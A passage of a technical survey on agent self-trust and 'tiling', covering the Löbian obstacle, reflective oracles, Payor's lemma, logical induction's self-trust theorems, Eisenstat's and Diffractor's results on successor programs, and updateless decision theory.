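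The Löbian obstacle returns in another form. An agent with a proof limit could show for each k that its proofs of up to k characters were correct, but could not show this for all k at once. The probabilistic agent knows each of its probabilities as precisely as it likes, yet is certain that the general principle is false. A predecessor would need that principle to approve a successor without listing the successor's possible beliefs.

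Good self-knowledge doesn't guarantee good decisions either. A reader of the announcement gave an example in which an agent chooses between two options. Let R be the sentence "P(R) < 0.1", so that P(R) is 0.1. Option A pays 10 if R is false and nothing if R is true, while option B always pays 5. A is therefore worth 9 on average. But suppose the agent judges each option by its beliefs conditional on choosing that option. If it is going to choose B, it assigns probability 0 to choosing A, and the reflection principle does not constrain beliefs conditional on an event with probability 0. The agent may then believe that R would probably be true if it chose A, which makes B look better and leads it to choose B.

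Another reader replied that an agent could calculate the payoff of each option directly, without estimating its own probability of choosing that option, and expected such agents to play the equilibria of ordinary game theory. The theory of reflective oracles developed this idea.

### Programs that can ask about themselves

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) considered programs that reason about one another, rather than sentences. Their example is matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player runs the other's program to predict its choice, both run forever. Even if both predicted correctly, one of them would always do better by switching.

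A halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any ordinary program eventually stops, doesn't help. Players that use the oracle are no longer ordinary programs, so it can't determine whether they stop. A stronger oracle can, but it can't do so for players that use the stronger oracle. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes this hierarchy, in which no machine can answer such questions about machines of its own type. The theories T, T+1 and T+2 formed the same pattern.

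A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. Each question has the form "Does program M return 1 with probability greater than p?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

This freedom is enough to deal with the liar paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program will return 1 with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always gave the same answer, it would be wrong. But if it answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

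Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle can meet these conditions for all programs at once. For some finite sets of questions, one can compute the answers. Suppose there are n questions, and the programs they concern each consult the oracle at most B times and ask only questions from the set. Then there is a game with n(2B + 1) players whose equilibria give suitable answers. For the liar program, this game has three players.

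An agent can use the oracle to maximise expected utility. Suppose it must choose between actions 0 and 1, whose utilities u₀ and u₁ are between 0 and 1. It writes a program that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half. The answer is yes if action 1 is better and no if action 0 is better. If action 0 pays $20, with utility 1, and action 1 pays $15, with utility 0.75, the program returns 1 with probability 0.375. The oracle answers no, and the agent takes the $20.

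The utilities can be fixed numbers or the results of simulating a world that contains other agents of the same kind, including copies of the agent. The simulation doesn't run forever, because each of these agents consults the oracle once and then acts. In matching pennies, the only consistent possibility is that each player chooses heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues showed that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. They also showed that every Nash equilibrium arises from some reflective oracle.

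Reflective oracles are not computable either, but some come close. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses them in a construction that is computable in the limit, which means that a program can keep revising its answers and each one will eventually stop changing, but no program can tell in general when that has happened.

### Agents that learn to predict themselves

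The 2015 agents start with a complete description of the world, or of the worlds they think possible. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have to learn which world they are in and what they themselves will do in it. Such an agent starts by assigning probabilities to many "universes", which are programs that generate both its observations and its actions. It therefore updates its beliefs about itself and its surroundings together.

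If the agent gives the true universe a positive probability at the start, its predictions converge to the true probabilities, even if the other agents in that universe keep learning and changing. Game theorists call this positive starting probability a grain of truth. An agent that is part of the universe has difficulty meeting this condition. An ideal agent that considers every computable universe is not computable, so the universe that contains it is not among those it considers. With a reflective oracle, the agent can consider universes whose programs use the oracle, including those that contain agents like itself. Meulemans and colleagues proved that their agents then have a grain of truth and make consistent predictions about one another.

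The agents of Meulemans and colleagues can act differently from the 2015 agents of Fallenstein and colleagues, for example in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. The 2015 agents evaluate each action by what it would cause while the copy's choice stays fixed, so they defect. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues treat their own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose. If they recognise the copy, they expect it to cooperate if and only if they do, so they cooperate.

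In these models, an agent can have accurate beliefs about a successor that uses the same oracle, but only because it can work out how likely the successor is to take each action. This does not satisfy the Vingean principle. *Vingean reflection*, a LessWrong entry, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched for moves, so they had good reason to think it was trying to win. With a reflective oracle, they could have asked for the probability of each move.

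The predecessor and the successor also have the same oracle, so the successor is no better at reasoning. Reflective oracles therefore leave out the hard case for self-trust, in which a predecessor has to approve a successor smarter than itself. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* points out that both these oracles and Christiano's logic allow the endless delay of the procrastination paradox.

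### Payor's lemma

Losing Löb's theorem also has a cost. Two copies of FairBot cooperate because of the theorem, so agents that act on high probabilities cannot rely on the same argument. They may be able to use a lemma by James Payor, who also devised the chocolate problem:

If T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then T ⊢ x.

Andrew Critch explains the lemma in plain words in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. The lemma's hypothesis is that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it is trustworthy, and its conclusion is that the group cooperates.

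When □ means provability, the lemma adds nothing to what Löb's theorem can prove. By Löb's theorem, □(□x → x) is equivalent to □x, so the two results have equivalent hypotheses. But the lemma's proof is simpler and doesn't need a self-referential sentence or internal necessitation. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a post from March 2026, compares the two approaches using diagrams of possible worlds, in which each step away from the actual world represents one player imagining another. Showing that two programs cooperate requires going two worlds deep with Payor's approach and four with Löb's.

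Demski adapted the lemma to probabilities in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*, posted in March 2023. Here B(φ) means "P(φ) > c", for a fixed threshold c between 0 and 1. Demski assumes two rules.

- If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ P(φ) = 1.
- If T ⊢ φ → ψ, then T ⊢ P(φ) ≤ P(ψ).

The first rule gives T ⊢ B(φ) whenever T ⊢ φ, and the second gives T ⊢ B(φ) → B(ψ) whenever T ⊢ φ → ψ. The probabilistic lemma is that if T ⊢ B(B(x) → x) → x, then T ⊢ x. Its proof is Payor's, with B in place of □.

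1. T ⊢ x → (B(x) → x), since a conditional follows from its own second half.
2. T ⊢ B(x) → B(B(x) → x), from step 1 and the second rule.
3. T ⊢ B(B(x) → x) → x, by assumption.
4. T ⊢ B(x) → x, from steps 2 and 3.
5. T ⊢ B(B(x) → x), from step 4 and the first rule.
6. T ⊢ x, from steps 3 and 5.

No probability is lost along the way, even though errors add up in Armstrong's version of distribution. If c is 0.9, an agent that believes both φ → ψ and φ to that degree can conclude only that P(ψ) is more than 0.8. Step 2 avoids this loss because the conditional in step 1 is a theorem, not just something the agent thinks likely.

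Armstrong's counterexample does not affect the lemma. Let x be the contradiction F. T proves that P(F) is low, so it proves B(F) → F, and by the first rule it proves B(B(F) → F). If T also proved that this implies F, it would prove F and be inconsistent. So a consistent T doesn't satisfy the lemma's hypothesis for F.

Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, applied the lemma to agents with different standards of evidence. Suppose three agents have thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and let E be the statement that all three cooperate. Each agent cooperates if the probability of the claim "if P(E) > 0.9, then E" exceeds its own threshold. T can prove that all three cooperate if this probability is above 0.9. That is the lemma's hypothesis with c = 0.9, so T proves E. The argument assumes that the agents share one P.

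A commenter extended this to the case where each of the three agents has only a 95 per cent chance of cooperating when its condition holds. T can then prove that P(E) is at least 0.85, but it cannot prove E. Demski found it interesting that the argument still worked, but pointed out that the link to actual cooperation is looser, because it depends on how good the agents' probabilities are.

### Are the rules consistent?

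Demski was not sure that any sensible P obeys these rules. A P that gives every sentence probability 1 satisfies both, but it is useless. To exclude it, he suggested two more rules: a sentence that T refutes has probability 0, and P(φ) + P(ψ) always equals P(φ and ψ) + P(φ or ψ). The four rules let T reason about the probabilities of sentences that mention those same probabilities, which may make the rules inconsistent. Demski left that question open. Christiano's reflection principle does not settle it, because the principle concerns what an agent knows about the values of its probabilities, while the lemma requires T to know the rules those probabilities obey.

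Kumar assumed that P(φ) = 1 exactly when T proves φ, and argued from this that Christiano's logic already satisfies the lemma's two rules. Demski replied that the assumption is false, because P(G) = 1 although G is neither true nor provable. Kumar's derivation of the second rule has another gap. Suppose that T ⊢ φ → ψ, and that both sentences have probability exactly c. The agent is then unsure whether P(φ) is slightly above c, and likewise for P(ψ). The reflection principle does not guarantee that P(ψ) is above c whenever P(φ) is. Kumar later wrote that the post's framing was somewhat confused, but stood by some of its core intuitions.

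The four rules seem to be consistent, by an argument that logicians have used for theories of truth. We build P in stages, starting with the natural numbers and any choice of P. At each later stage, a sentence gets probability 1 if it was true at the previous stage and 0 if it was false. Each of the four rules then holds from some stage onwards. For example, if φ is true at every stage after the tenth, then "P(φ) = 1" is true at every stage after the eleventh. A proof uses the rules only finitely many times, so every theorem of T is also true from some stage onwards. A contradiction is never true, so T does not prove one.

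However, consistency alone is of little use to an agent. Let λ be the sentence "P(λ) < 0.5". Its truth value changes at every stage, and at every other stage the agent gives λ a probability of 1, so it is certain that P(λ) is below 0.5 when P(λ) is actually 1.

Christiano's reflection principle rules out such mistakes, and it can apparently be combined with Demski's rules. The combination adds to T everything that follows from the four rules and considers only coherent assignments that are certain of this larger theory. The rules describe these assignments correctly, so the fixed-point argument still works and yields a P that also satisfies the reflection principle. Both this argument and the one by stages are inferences from known methods, not published answers to Demski's question. *Payor's Lemma*, a LessWrong page last edited in May 2026, still presents the probabilistic version as something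 that might work.

Philosophers have also studied how to assign probabilities to sentences that refer to those same probabilities. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) looks for axioms that a rational person's probabilities could obey in ordinary logic when such sentences are included. Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* instead gives some sentences a range of probabilities, not a single one.

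Even if the rules are consistent, the lemma gives agents a way to cooperate in a game they already know, but no criterion for when a predecessor should approve a successor. In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski looked for a general decision procedure based on the lemma. One based on Löb's theorem already exists for agents that act on proofs, but two agents using it may fail to cooperate because one reasons in PA and the other in PA+1, even if both are confident that both theories are sound. A procedure based on Payor's lemma might tolerate such differences, but Demski did not yet know how to formulate one for probabilities.

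## Can a computable reasoner learn to trust its later beliefs and actions?

No program can compute a probability assignment that satisfies Christiano's reflection principle. But a program can start with poor probabilities and keep improving them, so that its mistakes about itself shrink towards zero. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes such a program, called a logical inductor, and proves that it comes to trust its later beliefs.

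Garrabrant and colleagues studied uncertainty about facts that thinking alone could settle, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the digit is odd, then its oddness is a theorem, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2", and a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. For reasoners that need time to work out the digit, Garrabrant and colleagues used a looser standard taken from betting.

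### A market in mathematical statements

On each day n, the reasoner receives a finite list of theorems, such as everything that T proves in at most n characters. It then publishes a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ, which is also the probability it assigns to φ. A price of 0.75 means that anyone may buy or sell, for 75 cents, a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false.

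A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. Its orders may depend on prices up to and including today's, but must vary continuously with them, so a tiny price change can cause only a small change in an order. An *efficient* trader must also write down its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

We value a trader's holdings on day n under every way of calling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems listed so far. A trader *exploits* the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit over time. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks only what it spends before the theorem appears on the list, and gains 50 cents every day from then on.

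Traders can also profit from sentences that T never decides. Suppose T proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends $5, and the shares are together worth at least $10 as soon as "φ or ψ" appears on the list.

A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed one by pooling all the efficient traders. They list the traders, include a copy of each for every whole-dollar budget, and scale back any trade that could exceed the copy's budget. The copy of the kth trader with a budget of b dollars enters the pool with weight 2^−(k+b).

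Each day, the program looks for prices at which the pool as a whole can gain almost nothing. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the pool's orders vary continuously with prices. The theorem is applied to a rule that raises the price of whatever the pool wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell. At a fixed point of this rule, the pool buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot make a profit. By trial and error, the program finds fractions close enough to the fixed point that the pool gains at most 2^−n dollars on day n, and less than $1 over all time. This means that no efficient trader can exploit the market. If one did, the pool's gains would be unlimited too, since that trader has a fixed weight in the pool and the others can lose only a limited amount.

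### Trusting a theory without a proof that it is sound

A logical inductor must learn patterns to avoid being exploited. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be theorems of T that a program can write down quickly, however long their proofs are. Then P_n(φ_n), the price of φ_n on day n, approaches 1. If this price kept falling below 0.9, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof and make at least ten cents a share. The inductor can therefore become confident in φ_n long before its proof appears. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to G. H. Hardy, who in their story learns to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

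Logical induction helps with the guarantees that an agent with a proof limit needs. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. If T is consistent, it proves for each n that no proof in T of at most f(n) characters ends in a contradiction. By Friedman's lower bound, T's shortest proof of this statement is at least as long as a fixed positive power of f(n). For large n, a logical inductor is nearly certain of the statement by day n, without needing the proof.

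The same reasoning applies to statements about safety. Suppose a program can quickly write down a list of actions a₁, a₂, …. For each n, T proves "if Safe(a_n) has a proof of at most f(n) characters, then Safe(a_n)" by a finite check. The inductor therefore learns to believe these instances of the length-limited soundness schema, without ever writing out the long proofs.

A program that trusted every theory until it saw a contradiction would do as well on these statements, but it would also trust inconsistent theories whose contradictions had not yet been found. If a program can quickly list inconsistent theories, a logical inductor learns to disbelieve the nth one by day n, even when the shortest contradiction is very long.

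The inductor never becomes certain that no proof in T, of any length, reaches a contradiction. If T is sound, it can neither prove nor refute that statement, and the price of an undecided sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. If the price instead fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on. The trader would spend at most $1 in total, but the shares could be worth any number of dollars because T never refutes the sentence.

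All this is trust in T. The inductor's trust in itself depends on its beliefs about its own prices.

### Why the liar paradox does no damage

The prices are computable, so T can express statements about them, such as "P_n(φ) is greater than 0.7". *Logical Induction* proves that the inductor's beliefs about its present prices become accurate. For any efficiently computable list of sentences φ_n, any two bounds a and b, and any efficiently computable margins δ_n that shrink to zero, there are errors ε_n, also shrinking to zero, such that the following holds on every day n.

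- If P_n(φ_n) lies between a + δ_n and b − δ_n, the inductor gives "a < P_n(φ_n) < b" a probability above 1 − ε_n.
- If P_n(φ_n) lies below a − δ_n or above b + δ_n, it gives that statement a probability below ε_n.

The theorem guarantees nothing when the price is within δ_n of one of the bounds. This gap keeps the liar paradox from causing a contradiction. Let χ_n be the sentence "P_n(χ_n) < 0.8". The only stable price is 0.8, as with the similar sentence W in Christiano's logic, and P_n(χ_n) approaches it. For large n, the inductor is nearly certain that the price lies between 0.79 and 0.81, but it assigns a probability of only about 80 per cent to the price being below 0.8.

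This is possible because a trader's orders must vary continuously with the price, so they cannot change sharply over a very small price difference. A trader that bought χ_n at any price below 0.8 and sold it at any price from 0.8 upwards would trade at every price. But if a continuous trader buys at 0.79 and sells at 0.81, there must be some price in between at which it does neither.

### Trusting beliefs that it does not yet have

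Let f(n) be a day later than n, such as 2n or 2^n. (The theorems require only that calculating f(n) takes no longer than a fixed power of f(n).) We write E_n(X) for the inductor's expected value on day n of a quantity X between 0 and 1. To form this expectation, it adds up the prices of the statements "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n" and so on, and divides by n. The first theorem about later beliefs is

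P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n("P_f(n)(φ_n)"),

where ≈ means that the difference tends to zero as n grows. In words, today's probability equals today's expectation of the later probability. If the inductor thinks there is a two-thirds chance that its probability for φ will be 0.9 and a one-third chance that it will be 0, its probability today should already be 0.6. A corresponding theorem holds for expected values: E_n(X_n) ≈ E_n("E_f(n)(X_n)").

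A betting argument shows roughly why. Suppose that φ costs 30 cents today, while the inductor expects its price on day f(n) to be 50 cents. A trader can buy φ for 30 cents and sell, for 50 cents, a bundle of shares that pays φ's price on day f(n). On that day, the trader sells φ for exactly what it owes on the bundle, so it keeps 20 cents whatever the price is. If such gaps kept appearing, the trader would exploit the market.

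This theorem alone allows the later probabilities to be worse than today's, so long as they are right on average. The self-trust theorem goes further. For a threshold p, it states roughly that

P_n(φ_n, given that P_f(n)(φ_n) > p) is at least p,

up to an error that vanishes as n grows. Suppose that the inductor currently gives φ a probability of 0.3, and gives a probability of 0.2 to its price rising clearly above 0.95 by day f(n). It must then give a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, less a small error, to the price rising *and* φ being true. The other 0.11 or so of its belief in φ covers the cases in which the price does not rise.

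The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "P_f(n)(φ_n) > p" with a gradual one. The condition counts as 0 when the later price is at most p and as 1 when the price exceeds p by some small margin. In between, it increases in a straight line. With this weight w, the theorem is

E_n("w if φ_n is true, and 0 if it is false") ≥ p × E_n("w"), up to a vanishing error.

A sharp condition would make the theorem false. Let φ_n be the sentence "P_f(n)(φ_n) < 0.5". If the later price is 0.5 or more, φ_n is false, so the inductor should give φ_n a probability near 0 when it conditions on that fact. If it learns only that the later price is very close to 0.5, it gives φ_n a probability of about 0.5. The inductor can therefore trust its later self in general and still expect its current judgment to be more accurate about a sentence designed to mislead that later self. *A Formal Approach to the Problem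 of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), an abridged account of the same work, describes this as limited-precision access to later beliefs.

Armstrong's counterexample to a probabilistic Löb's theorem did not give an agent this kind of trust. An agent that will act later if it gives Safe(a) a probability of 0.9 can now conclude that Safe(a) would be about 90 per cent likely in that case. It can do so without predicting the later probability or the reasons behind it, which satisfies the Vingean principle. The later self has also seen more theorems and had more time to think, whereas agents that share a reflective oracle are all equally good at reasoning. Löb's theorem is no obstacle, because the inductor's trust consists of approximate relations between prices, and T never has to prove that whatever the inductor comes to believe is true. However, the self-trust theorem applies only when the successor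 is the same program on a later day, so it does not cover a program that the agent has rewritten.

### What the theorems leave open on any given day

The self-trust theorem and similar theorems describe what happens as n grows without limit. If we change a logical inductor's prices on a finite number of days, it remains a logical inductor, so we could set every price to 0 on day 23 and all the theorems would still hold.

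We also cannot calculate in general how long it takes a theorem's price to get close to 1 and stay there. Suppose a computable function gave, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then decide whether any given φ is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof of φ and one for a margin that φ's price falls outside after the day the function gives. If φ is not a theorem, its price settles below 1, so the second search eventually finds such a margin. One of the searches would therefore always succeed. But no program can decide for every sentence whether T proves it, so no such function exists.

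The limit on traders' winnings is also very loose. In the construction, the pool gains less than $1 and the other traders lose at most $2 of the pool's money, so the kth trader with a budget of b dollars wins less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the hundredth trader with a budget of one dollar, the limit is almost 8 × 10^30 dollars. A mistake that this trader can exploit could therefore last a very long time. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

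An agent, by contrast, has to decide on a particular day. If it is considering on day 1,000 whether to replace its program, a theorem about the limit doesn't guarantee that its estimate that day is any good. The theorems do rule out making the same exploitable mistake forever, which is more useful to an agent facing many similar decisions than to one facing a single irreversible one.

### From later beliefs to later actions

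A logical inductor assigns probabilities but makes no decisions. An agent that uses one can have good reason to trust its later beliefs but still doubt its later choices, for instance because it may by then face options it has never learned to evaluate. By 2018, Sam Eisenstat, a MIRI researcher, had found a setting in which trust in beliefs leads to trust in actions.

In this setting, an agent chooses 0 or 1 on every turn. A computable utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each infinite sequence of choices. The function is also continuous, so choices in the distant future make little difference. This continuity blocks the procrastination paradox. The agent gets its estimates from a logical inductor whose traders can see the record of past choices. On turn t, it estimates the utility of choosing 0 and then following its own program, and does the same for 1. It takes the action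 with the higher estimate, or 0 if the estimates are equal.

A naive version of the theorem is trivial because utility is continuous, which means that later choices affect it less and less. For example, if all choices from turn t onwards can together change utility by at most 0.9^t, then those from turn 100 onwards can change it by less than 0.00003, and in the limit every plan looks equally good. Eisenstat's theorem therefore rescales utility on each turn according to how much the remaining choices can change it.

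The theorem assumes that, as t grows, the agent's estimate for "whatever I choose now" approaches its estimate for the specific action it chooses. For the actual history, this is plausible in most environments. If the estimates were 0.6 for "whatever I choose" and 0.7 for the best action, a trader could buy the cheaper bet, sell the more expensive one, and profit when the agent took the best action. But the assumption must also hold if we change any of the last c choices in the history, where c is a constant. The agent must therefore be competent even in situations that its own program would not have brought about.

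Let B be a rival rule that fixes a choice for every turn, and suppose a program can quickly calculate those choices from the turn number alone. The theorem compares following one's own program throughout with following B for k turns and one's own program after that. The proof increases k one turn at a time, and each comparison holds up to an error that vanishes as t grows.

1. The agent's estimate for its own program is about the same as its estimate for the action it takes now, by the starting assumption.
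2. Its estimate for that action is at least its estimate for B's action, because the agent takes the action it rates higher. So its own program is at least as good as B for one turn.
3. Today's estimate for B for k turns is about the same as what the agent expects to estimate for that plan on turn t + k, by the theorem about later expectations.
4. On turn t + k, in a history where B made the last k choices, the agent's own next choice is at least as good as B's, by the argument of steps 1 and 2.
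5. So B for k turns is at least as good, in today's estimate, as B for k + 1 turns.

By these comparisons, the agent's own program is at least as good as letting B act for one turn, which is at least as good as letting B act for two turns, and so on. The argument stops when the history contains more altered choices than the starting assumption allows. So the expected gain from handing control to B for a constant number of turns tends to zero or becomes negative, even after the rescaling.

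The published theorem also requires a known, efficiently computable bound on how fast the estimates in the starting assumption approach each other. That condition seems unnecessary. Suppose that from some turn onwards the later estimates always differ by less than 0.01. T can calculate the prices, so it can prove each instance of this, and the inductor learns to expect such patterns. The same argument works for every smaller margin.

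The other restrictions are harder to remove. Some of them reflect limits on computation and data, while others come from self-reference.

### Actions that the agent cannot evaluate

Because the utility function accepts any sequence of choices, the agent can calculate what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Few real environments allow this. An agent could instead estimate utility conditional on making certain choices, but it would have to divide by their probability. If it gives each of ten unusual choices a probability of 1 per cent, independently of the others, the sequence has a probability of 10^−20. An error of one billionth in the numerator would then ruin the estimate.

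*Logical Induction* gives an example of how such a division can go wrong. An inductor that has not yet learned how "and" works for two sentences might assign a probability of 0.01 to one of them and 0.12 to their conjunction. Without a cap, the conditional probability would be 1,200 per cent.

An agent that sees only the results of the actions it takes can also keep underrating an action because it never tries it. Rewriting its own source code is an extreme case, since the agent may never have done it. The problem is a shortage of data and does not depend on self-reference. Someone who always eats at the same restaurant can underrate the others in the same way.

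Self-reference does cause trouble when the environment contains a prediction of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave an open box containing $1,000. Eisenstat's agent can recalculate earlier rounds with a different choice but the same prediction. It finds that taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more, so it learns to take both, and the predictor leaves the closed box empty. More data would not help, because the agent evaluates its options as if the prediction were independent of its choice.

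### Forgotten choices and rivals that are hard to simulate

The traders need a record of past choices because a logical inductor does not select which sentences to evaluate. After 100 turns there are about 10^30 possible histories, and without the record the traders might never find the sentences about the actual history.

Suppose the agent instead remembers only its last five choices and describes everything earlier as "what my program did". It considers following B for eight turns. By the end, it will have forgotten B's first three choices and will assume that its own program made them. Its estimate will then be about the wrong history, so today's agent can't rely on that estimate. The theorem now covers only about as many turns as the agent remembers, however large c is.

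This obstacle comes from limited memory, although self-reference can add to it. If the agent rewrites itself, "what my program did" may refer to a program that is no longer running. One solution is to define the history through the whole chain of rewrites, where the nth program makes the nth choice.

Eisenstat's theorem covers only a rival B whose choices the agent can work out in advance with its limited computation, because the proof replaces "what B does" with B's specific choices. B therefore cannot respond to the environment or consult the inductor's later prices. This excludes rivals about as capable as the agent, and so most successors it might want to build. Unlike the self-trust theorem, Eisenstat's theorem does not respect the Vingean principle. With more computing power the agent could simulate its current rivals, but a rival with the same extra power might simulate the agent,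 and then self-reference would become a problem too.

### Environments that punish the expected choice

Some environments are designed to violate the starting assumption. For example, one could simulate the agent, then give a utility of 0 to the action it will choose and 1 to the other action. The agent learns that "whatever I choose" is worth 0. But it cannot predict its choice, so it gives each action a probability of about one half and estimates that each is worth about one half. The assumption requires the estimates for "whatever I choose" and for the chosen action to converge, but they never do.

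The cause is self-reference, as in the liar paradox. If the agent came to expect that it would choose 0, then 1 would look better and it would choose 1. Thinking faster would not help, because the environment would simulate the faster agent.

Such an environment also gives the agent a good reason to rewrite itself. If the environment keeps simulating the old program, a successor that chooses differently can escape the punishment. Keeping the old program would then be a mistake, so we should not expect a tiling theorem that holds in every environment.

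### The receding island

Eisenstat's theorem covers a constant number of turns. To cover a period that grows with t, the agent would need more and more approximations to be accurate at the same time. Each one eventually becomes accurate, but perhaps not fast enough. Suppose the kth approximation takes 2^k turns to become accurate, and the agent needs one more approximation on every turn. On turn one million it needs a million accurate approximations, but only the first 19 are accurate.

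A swimmer deciding whether to set out for a distant island has a similar problem. She may be sure that she will arrive if she keeps swimming, but less sure that she will choose to keep swimming at every stroke. Small doubts about each stroke add up over a long swim, as small risks add up over many rewrites, so she may reasonably stay on shore even though the island is better. The island is also moving away, so by the time she trusts herself more at each stroke, she needs more strokes to reach it.

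Her doubts are about her own later choices, but self-reference does not cause them, since a relay team whose members trusted one another to the same degree would also stay on shore. The agent has its version of the problem because limited computation and data make its estimates converge slowly and unevenly. Later work on updateless agents, such as *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, does not assume self-trust separately. It shows that, under other assumptions, an agent's average preference for rewriting itself tends to zero, though the agent could still strongly prefer to rewrite itself on rare occasions.

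## When does an expected-utility maximiser have no wish to rewrite itself?

Eisenstat's theorem covers only rival programs whose choices the agent can work out in advance. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, written in 2018 by a researcher using the name Diffractor, tries to weaken this requirement. The present agent doesn't have to know what a rival program would do, as long as its successor will know by the time the successor acts.

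Diffractor wanted conditions under which an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers to hand over to a program of another kind. On each turn, the agent outputs an action and a program that will take over on the next turn. It chooses the action from those available and the program from a finite list, picking the pair with the highest expected utility conditional on choosing that pair. Utility depends on the actions that the whole chain of programs produces.

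### Copying a better program's move

The argument needs four assumptions.

- *Abstract and concrete estimates agree.* The estimate for "whatever I choose" equals the estimate for the action the agent in fact chooses. Eisenstat's theorem has a similar assumption, which fails if the agent treats a predictor's forecast as independent of its choice. Diffractor's agent treats its choice as evidence. Against a perfect predictor in matching pennies, it expects to lose with heads, with tails and with "whatever I choose", so its estimates agree.
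- *Fairness.* An action and a choice of successor are worth the same whichever program makes them.
- *Strategy stealing.* By the next turn, the maximiser will have worked out what each rival program would do, and it can do the same.
- *Conditional future-trust.* Take any fact that the agent will have settled by the next turn. Given that fact, its present estimate of utility equals what it now expects its next estimate to be.

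Diffractor explains strategy stealing with an environment that rewards the agent for doing the hamster dance. The agent is only fairly sure of the steps, while another program performs them perfectly. "Do whatever the dance program does next" may look better to the agent than any particular movement, so it has a reason to become the dance program, even though the environment is fair. But if the agent can run the dance program for one step and see that the next move is to raise the left arm, it can raise its own left arm and remain a maximiser.

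The proof runs as follows.

1. Suppose that on turn n − 1 the agent strictly prefers handing over to a rival B to handing over to a maximiser.
2. On turn n, the maximiser will know which action and successor B would choose, and it could choose them too. It will therefore rate its own choice at least as highly.
3. By fairness, that action and successor are worth the same when B chooses them.
4. The agent on turn n − 1 can follow this reasoning, so it knows that the next turn's estimates will not favour B.
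5. By conditional future-trust, its present estimates do not favour B either, which contradicts step 1.

If the agent breaks ties in favour of maximisers, the same argument applies on every later turn. The agent never has to predict its successor's action, so the proof satisfies the Vingean principle. The proof also needs only one turn of lookahead, which Diffractor hoped would keep small errors from building up over a long chain.

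Step 2 fails if the agent explores, meaning that it sometimes takes a random action to learn about it, because on those turns it doesn't take the action it rates highest. But an agent that never explores may go on underrating an action, for instance because it believes it would take that action only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. The theorems about logical inductors guarantee good conditional estimates only for actions whose probabilities shrink slowly enough that their sum over time is infinite, as with 1/n. Diffractor's proof therefore needs exploration to get good conditional estimates, even though step 2 rules it out.

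In the comments, one reader thought the fairness assumption was redundant because Diffractor had already defined utility as a function of actions. Diffractor replied that an environment could contain a fixed predictor of the maximiser. The environment's payoffs would depend only on actions, but learning that the maximiser had chosen an action could still lower that action's expected value. The reader also objected to conditional future-trust, since a logical inductor never becomes certain of a true sentence that its theory doesn't decide. Diffractor answered that the proof uses the assumption only for facts the agent has settled by the next turn, such as its own action, but later said they were less confident about it. The proof also relies on exact equalities, which a logical inductor reaches only in the limit.

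### Choosing what one would have committed to

Agents that update on what they observe can have another reason to rewrite themselves. In counterfactual mugging, a puzzle Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, an agent that would pay on heads has an expected gain of $45. After heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that updates on the coin will refuse. Before the flip, it would therefore prefer to rewrite itself as an agent that pays.

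Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this reason. A UDT agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before its current observation. It evaluates actions with its prior, the beliefs it held before observing anything, so it hands over the $10.

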